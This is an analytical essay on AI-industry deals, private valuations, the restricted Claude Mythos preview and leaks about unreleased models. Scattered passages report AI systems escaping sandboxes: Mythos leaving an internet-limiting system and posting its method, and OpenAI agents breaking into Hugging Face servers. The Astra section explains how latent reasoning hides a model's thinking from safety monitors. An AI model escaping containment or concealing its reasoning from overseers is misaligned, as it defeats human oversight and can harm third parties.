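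The companies' clearest public disagreement in 2026 was about who could sell OpenAI's products. In February Amazon agreed to distribute Frontier, OpenAI's platform for managing AI agents. According to Directions on Microsoft (2026), Microsoft hinted that it might dispute the arrangement but took no legal action. Microsoft and OpenAI said in a joint statement that month that Microsoft's exclusive licence and access to OpenAI's intellectual property were unchanged.

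Exclusivity ended two months later. GeekWire reported that the companies also removed the clause that could have cut Microsoft off from future models after a declaration of AGI. The announcement on Microsoft's blog covers rights to models and products but not research methods, so outsiders can't tell whether Microsoft kept its research rights, or for how long. The end of exclusivity lets OpenAI license the same technology to other companies, but it does not reduce what Microsoft can use. Nadella told investors that Microsoft planned to "fully exploit" its access, according to eWeek's *Nadella Says Microsoft Will 'Exploit' Its New OpenAI Deal*.

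Microsoft obtained all this without a seat on OpenAI's board. Waters (2026) reported in *Nadella's Courtroom Defense Highlights Microsoft's Deep Stake in OpenAI Amid Musk Lawsuit* that Nadella testified the agreement gave Microsoft rights to intellectual property but not control of the company. His testimony is only partly reassuring, because GeekWire found that Microsoft also had an effective veto over major decisions such as a merger or a change in OpenAI's structure.

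### Suppliers that also invest

Other suppliers have invested in developers on a similar scale, but they have published much less about access to technology. OpenAI and its partners announced their main terms themselves. Most of the figures for Anthropic come from its IPO filing. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) gives the amended minimums that Anthropic must spend with each cloud provider.

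| Deal | Money | Hardware or capacity | Published terms on technology or access |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Nvidia, September 2025 | Nvidia planned to invest up to $100bn in stages. It put $30bn into OpenAI's 2026 round | At least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems | The companies coordinate their plans for models and hardware |
| OpenAI and AMD, October 2025 | AMD gave OpenAI the right to acquire up to 160 million AMD shares | 6 gigawatts of AMD chips | The companies share technical expertise to improve future products |
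| OpenAI and Amazon, February 2026 | Amazon planned to invest $50bn | 2 gigawatts of Trainium capacity | Amazon is the only outside cloud company to distribute Frontier |
| Anthropic and Microsoft, November 2025 | Microsoft invests up to $5bn | At least $44.9bn of spending to 2033 | Microsoft offers Claude to its cloud customers |
| Anthropic and Nvidia, November 2025 | Nvidia invests up to $10bn | Nvidia chips, mainly through cloud providers | Engineers adapt Anthropic's models and Nvidia's future chips to each other |
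| Anthropic and Google, March 2026 | Google bought $10bn of shares and may provide up to $20bn more | 5 gigawatts of TPUs, with Broadcom, and at least $121.3bn of spending to 2033 | Some of the funding depends on revenue |
| Anthropic and Amazon, April 2026 | Amazon bought $5bn of shares and may provide up to $15bn more | Up to 5 gigawatts, and at least $110bn of spending to 2036 | Amazon's cloud business is Anthropic's "training partner" |

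Unlike the other deals, the AMD deal may make OpenAI a shareholder in its supplier. The capacity figures for Amazon and Google, and the phrase "training partner", come from Anthropic's funding announcement on the website of GIC, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund.

Early reports gave higher figures for the later funding. Axios' *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership* (2026) put Amazon's funding at up to $20bn, and Nolan put Google's at $30bn. The lower amounts in the table come from Zinner's account of the October filing.

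None of the terms in the table gives a supplier an explicit right to see an unreleased model. *AI Power Couple Recommits*, an article on Amazon's 2024 investment in Anthropic, asked whether Amazon had special access like Microsoft's at OpenAI, and noted that the companies hadn't said in their announcements. The contracts Anthropic has since filed are too heavily redacted for outsiders to tell. Still, some of the promised engineering would be difficult without sharing technical details. Nvidia, for example, can't adapt a future chip to Anthropic's needs unless Anthropic explains them.

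Suppliers also learn from the funding conditions. Google's further payments depend partly on Anthropic's revenue over the previous 12 months, so Google has to learn that figure before it pays. Amazon makes further money available in $5bn steps as Anthropic reaches milestones for computing capacity, which Amazon can largely check itself.

Anthropic has set clearer limits on its suppliers' votes than on what they know. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes Class N shares, which have the same economic rights as Class A shares but no vote except where the law requires one. Strategic business partners hold most of them. A Class N share generally becomes a voting Class A share when its owner sells it to an unaffiliated buyer.

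EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026) gives the two companies' expected stakes in Anthropic after the listing. Zinner reports that ownership is capped at 12% for Amazon and 14.99% for Google, though each investor may waive its cap. Amazon's projected stake exceeds its cap, either because Amazon would waive it or because the two figures count shares differently.

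Holding non-voting Class N shares also makes Amazon and Google harder for public investors to find in Anthropic's prospectus, though it doesn't restrict what the two companies' engineers learn. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Adding it Up*, observed that the prospectus identifies principal holders and related parties by their voting shares. Amazon and Google therefore don't appear in the sections where a reader would normally look for influential owners, even though the prospectus describes their contracts elsewhere.

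### Suppliers that compete with their customers

Anthropic's filing warned that Amazon, Google and Microsoft "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors", EconoTimes reported. All three have their own AI models. Amazon has also invested in OpenAI, Anthropic's closest competitor, and supplies Trainium capacity to both companies. Nvidia has invested in both.

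SpaceX is an even more direct competitor because its AI division develops the Grok models. Anthropic agreed to pay it up to $120.5bn for computing capacity, according to Zinner. SpaceX had already disclosed an earlier version of the deal in its listing documents, Bloomberg reported in *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026). In January 2025, staff at the US Federal Trade Commission warned that partnerships between cloud providers and AI developers could give the providers sensitive technical and business information that others lacked.

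A supplier that also develops AI models could use what it learns about a competing customer without copying any code. If it saw the customer reserve an unusually large training cluster, it could start its own next training run sooner. If several customers asked for the same change to a chip, it could guess where their research was heading. A chipmaker that doesn't develop models has less use for this information, but it still decides which customers receive scarce chips first.

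Owning shares in a customer reduces a supplier's temptation to misuse the customer's secrets but does not remove it. Cape Fear Advisors found that Amazon recorded its Anthropic holdings at $238.7bn, more than twice the minimum that Anthropic has promised to spend with it. But suppose that misusing a secret would add $10bn to the value of Amazon's own AI business. With a 14.7% stake, Amazon would lose more than that on its shares only if the misuse cut Anthropic's value by over $68bn. The stronger deterrent is probably the risk of losing cloud customers in every industry if they found out.

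Information barriers inside the supplier could help. A cloud provider could separate the engineers who run a developer's machines from those who train its own models, and record who looks at the developer's usage. There is little public evidence of such barriers. Microsoft and OpenAI described none in their joint announcements from October 2025 to April 2026. The secrecy around GPT-4 in 2022 limited how many people at Microsoft knew about the model, but it wasn't meant to keep the model from the company's product teams.

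A strict barrier would also defeat part of the purpose of Microsoft's licence, because Microsoft paid for rights to use OpenAI's technology in its own products and research. But if Anthropic has bought only computing capacity from Amazon and Google, those companies' model builders have no legitimate need to see its usage. The joint chip work makes the separation harder, since the supplier's designers need technical details from the customer.

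### Does private knowledge win capacity?

Suppliers have good reasons to commit capacity without knowing anything about an unreleased model. The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months* attributes Anthropic's rush for computing power to unexpected demand for two released products, Claude Code and Cowork. A supplier could see that demand in its own data centres and in Claude sales on its cloud platform.

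Anthropic's firmest commitments also look fairly ordinary next to its revenue. The minimums it owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft average roughly $34bn a year over the contracts' lives, while its revenue of $16.3bn in the first half of 2026 amounts to about $33bn over a full year. It also has the SpaceX deal and $161.2bn of equipment leases with Broadcom, so its total bills are much higher. But after initial periods that end in early 2027, either side can cancel the SpaceX agreements with 90 days' notice, which limits how far ahead SpaceX has to judge Anthropic's prospects.

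Several suppliers have protected themselves with financial terms. Anthropic must pay the three cloud providers' minimums even if it uses less capacity. Broadcom agreed to accept up to $42bn of notes in place of rent, at 9% interest, or 13% if Anthropic is in breach. Interest compounds quarterly, so $1bn of unpaid rent would grow to about $1.56bn in five years at 9%. Lenders set terms like these when they are worried about repayment, and these suppliers have reason to be. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) points out that Anthropic's customers can leave at any time, while its own commitments are fixed.

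Microsoft wanted evidence that OpenAI could sell its products, even though it knew more about OpenAI's unreleased model than most suppliers do. According to GeekWire's account of the court records, Mira Murati, then a vice president at OpenAI, wrote in notes from the time that $100m in revenue was the goal people at the company cited most often in 2022. Altman had told employees that Nadella and Scott considered the target necessary to justify a further investment of up to $10bn. Microsoft's leaders saw GPT-4 that year, and negotiations over the investment began that summer, before ChatGPT existed.

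The opposing view is strongest for deals that current revenue can't explain. OpenAI promised to buy $250bn of Azure services in October 2025, a year in which its revenue was about $13bn. Anthropic spent about twice its revenue on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2025. Suppliers that built capacity for these customers were betting on models that were unreleased or didn't exist yet. Microsoft's research rights gave it a better basis for that bet than a bank would have.

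But a supplier could make the same bet from public evidence, since each generation of released models had been more capable than the last and had attracted more customers. It could also pay in stages. Nvidia originally planned to invest in OpenAI as each gigawatt came into use, and Amazon's later payments to Anthropic follow a similar pattern. Paying in stages partly substitutes for a demonstration, because the supplier can stop if growth disappoints.

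Computing capacity can also help persuade investors. Axios reported that in April 2026 OpenAI sent investors a letter presenting its capacity as an advantage over Anthropic. Investors who couldn't inspect OpenAI's next model could at least compare OpenAI's published contracts with its competitors'.

Revenue and credit therefore explain most of the large contracts of 2025 and 2026 better than secret demonstrations do. Private knowledge probably matters more when a developer has few customers, as OpenAI did in 2019, or when a supplier must decide what kind of chip to build. It may also influence which of two creditworthy developers gets scarce capacity first, but readers can't tell from the published contracts how often that happens.

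## Mid-2024 to May 2026: Private valuations and models the public could not use

Investors could not have based their valuation of Safe Superintelligence (SSI) on revenue, because the company had none. Ilya Sutskever founded it in June 2024 with Daniel Levy, another former OpenAI researcher, and Daniel Gross, who had led AI work at Apple. According to Peers's *What SSI’s $5 Billion Valuation Really Means*, SSI had ten employees and no product three months later, when it raised $1bn at a valuation of $5bn. By April 2025 its valuation was $32bn.

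Investors might have paid such prices because they had seen something impressive in private. If that were common, the public could use private valuations as a clue to what unreleased models can do.

### Companies valued before they had a product

SSI seems to have shown its investors very little. The Decoder's *OpenAI co-founder Sutskever raises $2 billion for AI startup with no product* reports, citing the Financial Times, that even investors had received only limited insight into its research. Three people familiar with SSI said it was looking for new ways to build and scale language models, a description general enough that a competitor could have guessed it. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Co-Founder’s Firm Value Jumps Sixfold After $6 Billion Funding Round*, which draws on the same report, also describes SSI as telling its backers little. All of this comes from unnamed sources, and Greenoaks, which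 led the April round with $500m, may have learned more than the smaller investors.

Investors did not need much secret knowledge to justify SSI's price. An investor who thought SSI would be worth $1tn if it succeeded and nothing if it failed would break even at a $5bn valuation if the chance of success was 0.5%. At $32bn, the chance would have to be 3.2%. A good demonstration could raise an investor's estimate by those 2.7 percentage points, but so could a few well-known recruits or a general rise in enthusiasm for AI. An outsider who knows only the price can't tell which happened.

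Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, started Thinking Machines Lab in February 2025 and was talking to investors by April. In June, Bloomberg's *Murati’s Thinking Machines Raises Cash at $10 Billion Valuation* (2025) reported that the company had raised close to $2bn at a valuation of $10bn before the investment. In July, the company confirmed that it had raised $2bn at a valuation of $12bn (Fortune, 2025). That figure includes the new money, so the price had hardly changed. Fortune called it the largest seed round (a startup's first major funding round) ever, and noted that everyone still wanted to know what Murati was building.

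Some funds declined to invest because Murati's pitch contained nothing about products or financial plans, according to people familiar with the deal cited in McKay's *Former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Raises $2B for Thinking Machines*. The venture firm Andreessen Horowitz led the round anyway, and the minimum investment was $50m. Murati kept more board votes than all the other directors combined, so an investor couldn't expect to end the secrecy by joining the board.

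Thinking Machines lost some investors by saying so little, but still raised the money. Its backers already thought highly of Murati and the former OpenAI researchers working for her, so they had less need of a demonstration. The company may also have had nothing to demonstrate, since it was only a few months old.

Events in January 2026 suggest that investors were mainly paying for the people. Thinking Machines was planning a funding round at a $50bn valuation when Murati told employees in a meeting that she had fired Barret Zoph, a co-founder and the chief technology officer. Two more researchers resigned during the meeting, and OpenAI soon announced it had hired all three. By the end of the week five people had left, four of them for OpenAI, according to The Decoder's *Thinking Machines could face tough questions from investors after talent exodus*.

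The Decoder and *Thinking Machines Exodus Tests Investor Appetite for a $50 Billion Valuation* (Woo and Palazzolo) both described the departures as a test of whether investors would still invest at that valuation. A finished model would have stayed with the company when its researchers left. If investors had been valuing such a model, losing five people should have worried them less, although a model loses its lead quickly if nobody can improve it.

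Chip suppliers kept investing in both companies. Nvidia, AMD and the networking company Cisco joined Thinking Machines' first round, according to SiliconANGLE's *Thinking Machines, led by former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati, raises $2B* (2025). Nvidia later made what it called a significant investment in the company, which agreed to deploy at least one gigawatt of Nvidia's Vera Rubin systems. The Next Web's *Mira Murati resurfaces after 18 months with a warning about AI governance* reported that by June 2026 Thinking Machines had released one product and was previewing models that respond to continuous audio, text and video.

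### What Nvidia saw at SSI

SSI became less secretive in July 2026, at least with Nvidia. Nvidia said that it was investing after gaining rare access to SSI's secret research and that SSI had reached several significant research milestones (SiliconANGLE, *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform*, 2026). NVIDIA (2026) described the investment only as substantial, but a source put it at $5bn (Seetharaman, *Nvidia to invest $5 billion in Ilya Sutskever’s AI startup, source says*, 2026).

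SSI still had no product or revenue. It announced that the investment would let it increase its computing power tenfold within 12 months and that its research was now "worth scaling" (Dina, 2026, *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*).

Suppliers rarely confirm publicly that they had private access to a developer's research before investing. Nvidia had reportedly owned SSI shares since the April 2025 round, when SSI was telling its investors little. SSI may have shared more by 2026 because it had results to show and wanted far more hardware. The announcement supports the idea that private knowledge matters most when a developer has no customers.

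It leaves out most of what an outsider would need to judge the evidence. Nvidia might have watched a working model, tested one itself or only read the results of experiments. The companies also didn't publish a valuation for the new shares, and press reports kept using the $32bn figure from 2025, which can't reflect anything Nvidia learned in 2026.

### The restricted preview of Claude Mythos

Unlike SSI, Anthropic already had several successful products and tens of billions of dollars in annual revenue. On 7 April 2026 it announced a restricted preview of Claude Mythos, a model whose existence had leaked in March. The programme, Project Glasswing, let about 40 invited organisations use the model only for defensive cybersecurity. Anthropic wanted them to find and fix weaknesses in important software before attackers had access to similar models.

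*What Anthropic's too-dangerous-to-release AI model means for its upcoming IPO* (Nolan, 2026) lists Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and Cisco among the partners. Amazon and Microsoft were also Anthropic's investors and suppliers. Apple and Cisco are not on the lists of significant investors that Anthropic published for its February and May rounds.

Amazon and Microsoft could therefore use a model that the public could not. Anthropic gave them access so that they could secure software, and it gave the same access to companies with no known stake in it. The employees who searched for security flaws weren't necessarily the ones who decided how much to invest, but they could have told colleagues how good the model was.

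Although Mythos was unreleased, investors could learn a good deal about it from the test results Anthropic published. The Glasswing partners' main advantage over other investors was that they could test the model on their own problems.

### Safety, publicity or scarce hardware

Anthropic said it was withholding Mythos because the model could help attackers. It could find flaws in existing software and combine them into sophisticated attacks. Axios' *The wildest things Anthropic's Mythos pulled off in testing* reports that in one test the model broke out of a system that limited its internet access and posted details of its method on obscure public websites. Anthropic's Logan Graham told Axios that these abilities required a very different approach to security than the one used for the past few decades. The company promised not to release the model more widely until it had safeguards against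 misuse.

A source told Axios that OpenAI was finishing a comparable model and would also offer it only to a small group of companies. A competitor reaching the same conclusion is some evidence that the danger was real, though OpenAI may also have wanted the attention Anthropic was getting.

The preview was good publicity. Paulo Shakarian, a professor of AI at Syracuse University, told Nolan that working closely with industry on new risks appeals to chief security officers, who influence what software large companies buy. Anthropic was also reportedly preparing to list on the stock market, and the preview let it tell investors that it had a model too powerful to sell. Shakarian didn't suggest that the safety reasons were false, and a restriction can be sensible while also helping a company's reputation.

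Richard Whaling, lead researcher at the security startup Charlemagne Labs, shared Anthropic's concerns about misuse but thought the company was also short of computing power. Anthropic had implied that Mythos was many times larger and more expensive to run than Opus, its strongest widely available model. Early estimates suggested Anthropic might charge Glasswing participants about five times as much for Mythos. The company had also told Fortune that demand was straining its infrastructure at peak hours.

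Anthropic allowed only defensive work with Mythos and promised to cover the first $100m of participants' costs. A shortage of hardware doesn't explain all of these terms, because Anthropic could have rationed the model with a high price or a waiting list and let buyers use it for anything. But $100m was only about 0.3% of Anthropic's annualised revenue at the time, so the offer didn't prove that the company was making a large sacrifice for safety. And if Anthropic lacked the chips to sell Mythos widely, it lost fewer sales by holding the model back.

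By the end of May Anthropic was promising a wider release within weeks. It had been working on safeguards and had signed large new contracts for computing capacity, including one for SpaceX's existing data centres. The timing therefore fits both the safety explanation and the hardware one. Anthropic most likely thought a general release would be dangerous, and the shortage of chips probably made it easier to hold the model back.

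### The round of 28 May

On 28 May 2026 Anthropic raised $65bn at a post-money valuation of $965bn. It released Claude Opus 4.8 the same day but still limited Mythos to selected organisations.

Anthropic (2026) named more than 25 significant investors in its announcement. Altimeter Capital, Dragoneer, Greenoaks and Sequoia Capital led the round. The memory chip makers Micron, Samsung and SK hynix also took part. Another $15bn came from earlier commitments by large cloud companies, including $5bn from Amazon.

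No source says that the funds leading the round had used Mythos or seen a private demonstration. The announcement quotes four of their executives, none of whom mentions the model. Brad Gerstner of Altimeter credited Claude's latest advances with driving adoption among large organisations. Marc Stad of Dragoneer called the current technological progress "breathtaking", which could refer to a private demonstration, the published test results or the products anyone could buy.

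Amazon is the exception, since it was both a Glasswing partner and an investor in the round. But it had committed its $5bn before the round, as part of a broader computing deal, so its investment is weak evidence of what Mythos was worth to other investors.

There is no evidence that the funds saw anything, but an NDA may have kept both sides silent. Anthropic could easily have shown Mythos to the four lead investors. It is less likely to have given demonstrations to all its shareholders. Anthropic had roughly 300 shareholders by September, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Silicon Valley’s big money is about to get a lot bigger*.

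### A rough test using revenue

If investors paid extra for a hidden model, Anthropic's valuation should have risen faster than the business they could see. A simple check is to divide the valuation by annualised revenue, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year.

| Company and date | Post-money valuation | Annualised revenue | Valuation divided by revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February 2026 | $380bn | $14bn | 27 |
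| OpenAI, March 2026 | $852bn | $24bn | 36 |
| Anthropic, May 2026 | $965bn | $47bn | 21 |

Anthropic (2026) published the February figures when it raised $30bn, and the May figures in the same way. It said its annualised revenue had passed $47bn, so the true multiple may have been slightly lower. OpenAI (2026) said it was earning $2bn a month, or $24bn a year.

Between February and May, Anthropic's valuation rose about 2.5 times while its revenue rose about 3.4 times. At February's multiple of 27 times revenue, the company would have been worth about $1,280bn in May. Revenue growth was therefore more than enough to explain the higher valuation without a premium for Mythos.

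Very little of that growth could have come from selling Mythos, because annualised revenue had already reached $30bn when the preview began, more than double the February figure, and Anthropic was paying for the partners' early use.

The multiple fell even though Anthropic's revenue was growing faster. The company said in February that its revenue had been growing more than tenfold a year, or about 1.8-fold every three months. Revenue then more than tripled in roughly three months. Investors usually pay a higher multiple for faster growth, so the fall suggests that they expected a slowdown or doubted that the latest figures would last.

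Three objections could weaken this conclusion. The first is that investors might have agreed on the price weeks before the announcement, when revenue was lower. *Anthropic* (Rolfes, 2026), an analysis for the data company PitchBook, puts annualised revenue at $9bn at the end of 2025 and $30bn in April 2026. With those earlier figures, the multiple still falls by about a quarter, from 42 for the February round to 32 for the May round.

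Anthropic's accounting could also distort the comparison. Rolfes notes that the company counts as revenue everything customers spend on its models through cloud resellers, including the resellers' share. Amazon and Google, which are also large business partners, may account for 15% to 30% of revenue. Rolfes estimates that without these amounts, revenue in May might have been only $25bn to $35bn, and the multiple 28 to 39. But the same adjustments would also raise the February multiple. To make the fall disappear, they would have to remove about a quarter of May's revenue and none of February's.

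The third objection is harder to answer, because nobody knows what investors would have paid without Mythos. Revenue multiples tend to fall as companies grow, since a company with $47bn of revenue has less room to multiply its sales than one with $14bn. If investors would otherwise have paid only 17 times revenue, Anthropic would have been worth about $800bn, and Mythos could explain the remaining $165bn or so. Even if the test shows that the price can be explained without a premium for Mythos, investors may still have paid one.

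Comparing companies doesn't reveal a premium either. Rolfes, using slightly different revenue figures from those in the table, puts the multiple at 25 for Databricks, which sells data software, 26 to 34 for OpenAI and 78 for Musk's xAI. Investors paid less per dollar of revenue for the developer with the best-known unreleased model than for Databricks. OpenAI's high multiple could reflect private knowledge, since the company was reportedly finishing its own restricted model only days after its round closed, but it could also reflect ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users.

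All these prices still depend on models that don't exist yet. Rolfes calculates that a $965bn valuation requires Anthropic to earn revenue of $345bn to $450bn in 2030, at least seven times the level it expected to reach by June 2026. Few investors would expect the models on sale in May to earn that much. They were betting on the next several generations, but could base that bet on Anthropic's public record of releasing better models and finding customers for them.

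### Why private prices are poor signals

Private companies sell shares too rarely for anyone to isolate the effect of one piece of news. If Anthropic had been listed, an analyst could have compared its share price just before and just after the Mythos announcement. Instead, it had two headline valuations, set three and a half months apart. Between them, its revenue tripled, it signed several very large computing contracts, and it fought publicly with the Trump administration.

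The headline, or post-money, valuation can also be higher than what investors think the whole company is worth. Investors in a funding round usually buy preferred shares, which can entitle them to get their money back before ordinary shareholders receive anything if the company is sold for a low price. The valuation is calculated as if every share were worth the price of a new one, even though other shares may lack this protection.

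The difference can be large for a risky startup. A fund that invests $2bn at a post-money valuation of $12bn owns one-sixth of the company. If the fund thinks there is a 30% chance that the company will sell for $26bn and a 70% chance that it will sell for $1bn, it expects an average sale price of $8.5bn. In the good case its share is worth about $4.3bn, and in the bad case it receives the whole $1bn because it is repaid first. The fund therefore expects to get back $2bn on average, so it breaks even at a valuation of $12bn, although it expects the company to be worth much less.

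Suppliers have reason to pay more for shares than an ordinary fund would, because some of the money comes back to them in sales. If SSI spent Nvidia's reported $5bn entirely on Nvidia's systems, and Nvidia made a gross profit of 60 cents on each dollar, Nvidia would get $3bn back and its SSI shares would have cost it $2bn. Nvidia could accept a price that a pension fund would refuse, even if both had seen the same research.

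According to figures in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026), Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank together accounted for about 90% of the round that valued OpenAI at $852bn. OpenAI named all three among its infrastructure partners. Amazon will pay $35bn of its $50bn only if OpenAI goes public or reaches a technological milestone. If Amazon had already seen convincing evidence that OpenAI would reach the milestone, it would have had less reason to wait.

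Ordinary funds probably had more influence on Anthropic's price in May, because the large cloud companies provided only $15bn of the $65bn. But The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that at least 95 investors had put money into both OpenAI and Anthropic, including Sequoia and Altimeter, two of the leaders of the May round. A fund that invests in both is mainly betting on AI as a whole, so its investment is poor evidence that it thinks either company has the better unreleased model.

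Sound Ventures, the talent manager Guy Oseary's firm, was one of the first investors to back both OpenAI and Anthropic, and it asked for permission to do so. The firm already owned a stake in OpenAI when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pitched to Oseary at home in about 2023. A person familiar with the matter said that Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman both agreed to let the firm invest in both companies.

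### Secondary sales

Information is even more uneven in a secondary sale. The seller may be an employee who uses the developer's unreleased models at work, while the buyer may know only what the public knows. Some buyers invest through a special-purpose vehicle, a fund set up to hold shares in a single company, and depend on what the fund's manager is willing and allowed to tell them. Menlo Ventures created one in 2024 that pooled many smaller investors' money into a $750m investment in Anthropic, and Thrive Capital set up a similar one for OpenAI.

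A careful buyer will therefore wonder why someone wants to sell. Suppose shares are worth $100 if the developer's next model is strong and $60 if it is weak, with even odds. A buyer who knows only the odds would pay $80. But employees who know the model is weak will all want to sell at that price, while those who know it is strong will mostly wait unless they need cash. If one in five employees who know the model is strong sells, there is only a one in six chance that a share on offer comes from a company with a strong model. That share is worth about $67, so the price can fall by a sixth without any bad news.

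In the spring of 2026 some owners of OpenAI shares reportedly couldn't find buyers for them. At about the same time, OpenAI was closing a record $122bn round, far more than those shareholders were trying to sell. Potential buyers may have thought OpenAI's $852bn valuation was too high, preferred Anthropic or suspected that the sellers knew something they didn't. They may also have wanted the protections that investors in a funding round receive.

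The unsold shares are only weak evidence that OpenAI's unreleased models were disappointing. Investors who had seen an impressive model would have had a reason to buy, but their NDAs or securities law might have stopped them. The people who knew most about OpenAI's next model may therefore have had little influence on the price.

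## 2023 to late 2026: How knowledge of unreleased models leaked

Nondisclosure agreements haven't kept unreleased models out of the news, though they may have stopped some investors from trading on what they had seen. Since 2023, outsiders have learned about these models from the press, an unsecured website, a supplier's stock-market filing and possibly bets on release dates. Some of these leaks revealed only that a model existed, while others also revealed how good it was, how it worked or what the developer was paying for computing power.

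| Date | What escaped | Apparent source | Time until official disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2023 | Existence: OpenAI had something newer than ChatGPT | Bill Gates, in a published interview | A few weeks |
| March 2023 | Existence and capability: GPT-4 was coming the following week and would handle more than text | Microsoft's German subsidiary | A few days |
| April 2023 | Plan: Anthropic wanted to train Claude-Next with about 10^25 operations | Slides made for investors, passed on by an unknown person | Anthropic released no model of that name |
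| November 2023 | Existence and claimed capability: OpenAI's Q* could do some mathematics | Unnamed sources | About 10 months |
| July 2024 | Existence and purpose: Q* had become Strawberry, a reasoning model | Unnamed sources | 2 months |
| December 2025 | Release date: GPT-5.2 was days away | Well-timed bets, possibly by insiders | Days |
| March 2026 | Existence, capability and cost: Claude Mythos | Accident in Anthropic's publishing system | Same day for its existence, 12 days for the full announcement |
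| March 2026 | Existence: OpenAI's "Spud" had finished the main stage of its training | Sam Altman's remarks to staff, passed to the press | Unclear |
| By early June 2026 | Contract: the price and length of Anthropic's computing deal with SpaceX | SpaceX's own securities filing | 4 to 5 months |
| September 2026 | Technique: a method that improved OpenAI's Astra but hid more of its reasoning | Unnamed sources | Unclear. OpenAI had already announced the model |
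| November 2026 | Capability: OpenAI and Anthropic had much stronger internal models that they struggled to control | More than two dozen unnamed sources | Partly public already |

The reports on Q* and Strawberry gave competitors up to ten months' warning that OpenAI was working on reasoning, but very little information about how to train a model to reason. Competitors who believed the reports still had to work that out themselves.

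### The Mythos files

On 26 March 2026 Fortune told Anthropic that anyone with some technical knowledge could read unpublished files from its website. *Anthropic left details of an unreleased model, invite-only CEO retreat* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's publishing system kept every draft, image and PDF in one central store and made each file public unless somebody marked it as private. Anthropic's staff had apparently forgotten to mark some of them. Ordinary visitors wouldn't have come across the drafts, but someone who knew how to query the store could get information about its contents without logging in, and then open the files.

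Alexandre Pauwels, a cybersecurity researcher at the University of Cambridge, examined the material for Fortune and found nearly 3,000 unpublished files. Many were leftovers such as banners and logos. The title of one image mentioned an employee's parental leave, and other material described an invitation-only retreat in the UK for the heads of large European companies.

The store also held two drafts of a blog post announcing a new model. They were identical except for the model's name, which was Mythos in one and Capybara in the other, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026). The subtitle of the Capybara draft still said that Anthropic had finished training Claude Mythos.

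According to the drafts, the model belonged to a new class, larger and more intelligent than Anthropic's Opus models. It scored "dramatically higher" than Claude Opus 4.6 on tests of programming, academic reasoning and cybersecurity, and was far ahead of any other model at cyberattacks and defence. Anthropic planned to offer it first to a small group of customers who would evaluate it for cybersecurity, and then gradually to more. The model was also very expensive to run, according to the drafts, and Anthropic wanted to make it much more efficient before a general release.

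Anthropic closed the store after Fortune's call. A spokesperson blamed human error in configuring the system, said none of Anthropic's AI tools were at fault, and described the files as early drafts that did not involve customer data or the company's core systems. Anthropic also confirmed that the model was real, called it "a step change" and said early-access customers were already testing it.

Some outside customers had been using the model, but none is known to have leaked information about it. The information became public through Anthropic's own website, which an NDA with those customers could not have prevented.

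The leak probably did Anthropic little damage. A competitor could infer that Anthropic had gained a lot by training a larger model, but the reported drafts gave no parameter count, training data or methods. Anthropic published detailed test results only 12 days later, too soon for a competitor to have trained a comparable model. Anthropic did lose control over when the news came out, just as OpenAI was preparing a major release of its own. The publicity may have helped Anthropic, but the company is unlikely to have staged the leak, because the leaked material included an image about an employee's parental leave.

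### The technique behind Astra

Most reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and safety researchers read those steps for signs of cheating or dangerous plans. The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* described an innovative technique that had improved OpenAI's forthcoming Astra model but would make less of its reasoning visible. OpenAI had already presented Astra as better at programming and operating computer applications, so the article's new information was the technique and its effect on visible reasoning.

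The Information filed the article under the keywords "recurrent depth" and "latent reasoning". A model with recurrent depth runs the same layers several times before it produces the next word. Running a block of layers eight times takes eight times as much computing as running it once, but produces no extra text for a monitor to read. Latent reasoning is the general term for reasoning done in a model's internal numbers instead of in text.

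Academic researchers had published work on both ideas by 2025, so the article was useful to competitors mainly because it suggested which published idea was worth an expensive test. Suppose a competitor has 20 promising ideas, one of which works, and testing each at full scale costs $50m. Trying them in random order would take 10.5 tests on average and cost about $525m. A reliable tip would reduce that to $50m. The true saving would be smaller, because the competitor would still have to work out how to train the model stably and run it cheaply.

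The article also gave people outside OpenAI a reason to ask how the company would monitor such a model. An employee worried about monitoring might have talked to a reporter without meaning to help competitors, but competitors would still have learned the same details.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

A month after the Astra article, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The company said they had mishandled sensitive information outside its established procedures, according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026). Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) reported that they were suspected of leaking model designs to an outside expert through Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

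The three published a four-page letter on 8 October denying that they had leaked concerns about Astra to The Information, and denying any wrongdoing in their dealings with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. OpenAI had asked METR to investigate an incident in which its AI agents escaped from a testing environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Korbak was METR's technical contact at OpenAI.

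Each of them also gave a separate account, collected in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026). Korbak said OpenAI told him, but only orally, that it was dismissing him for how he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Wang said she heard that she was dismissed for accessing an executive's email. She said OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting, and that she had asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it. Balesni had worked with other companies on keeping AI systems possible to monitor, and the letter said he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing anything.

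OpenAI said it had found a pattern of misconduct. In a statement quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), it said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It did not publish the evidence or say which information each person had mishandled.

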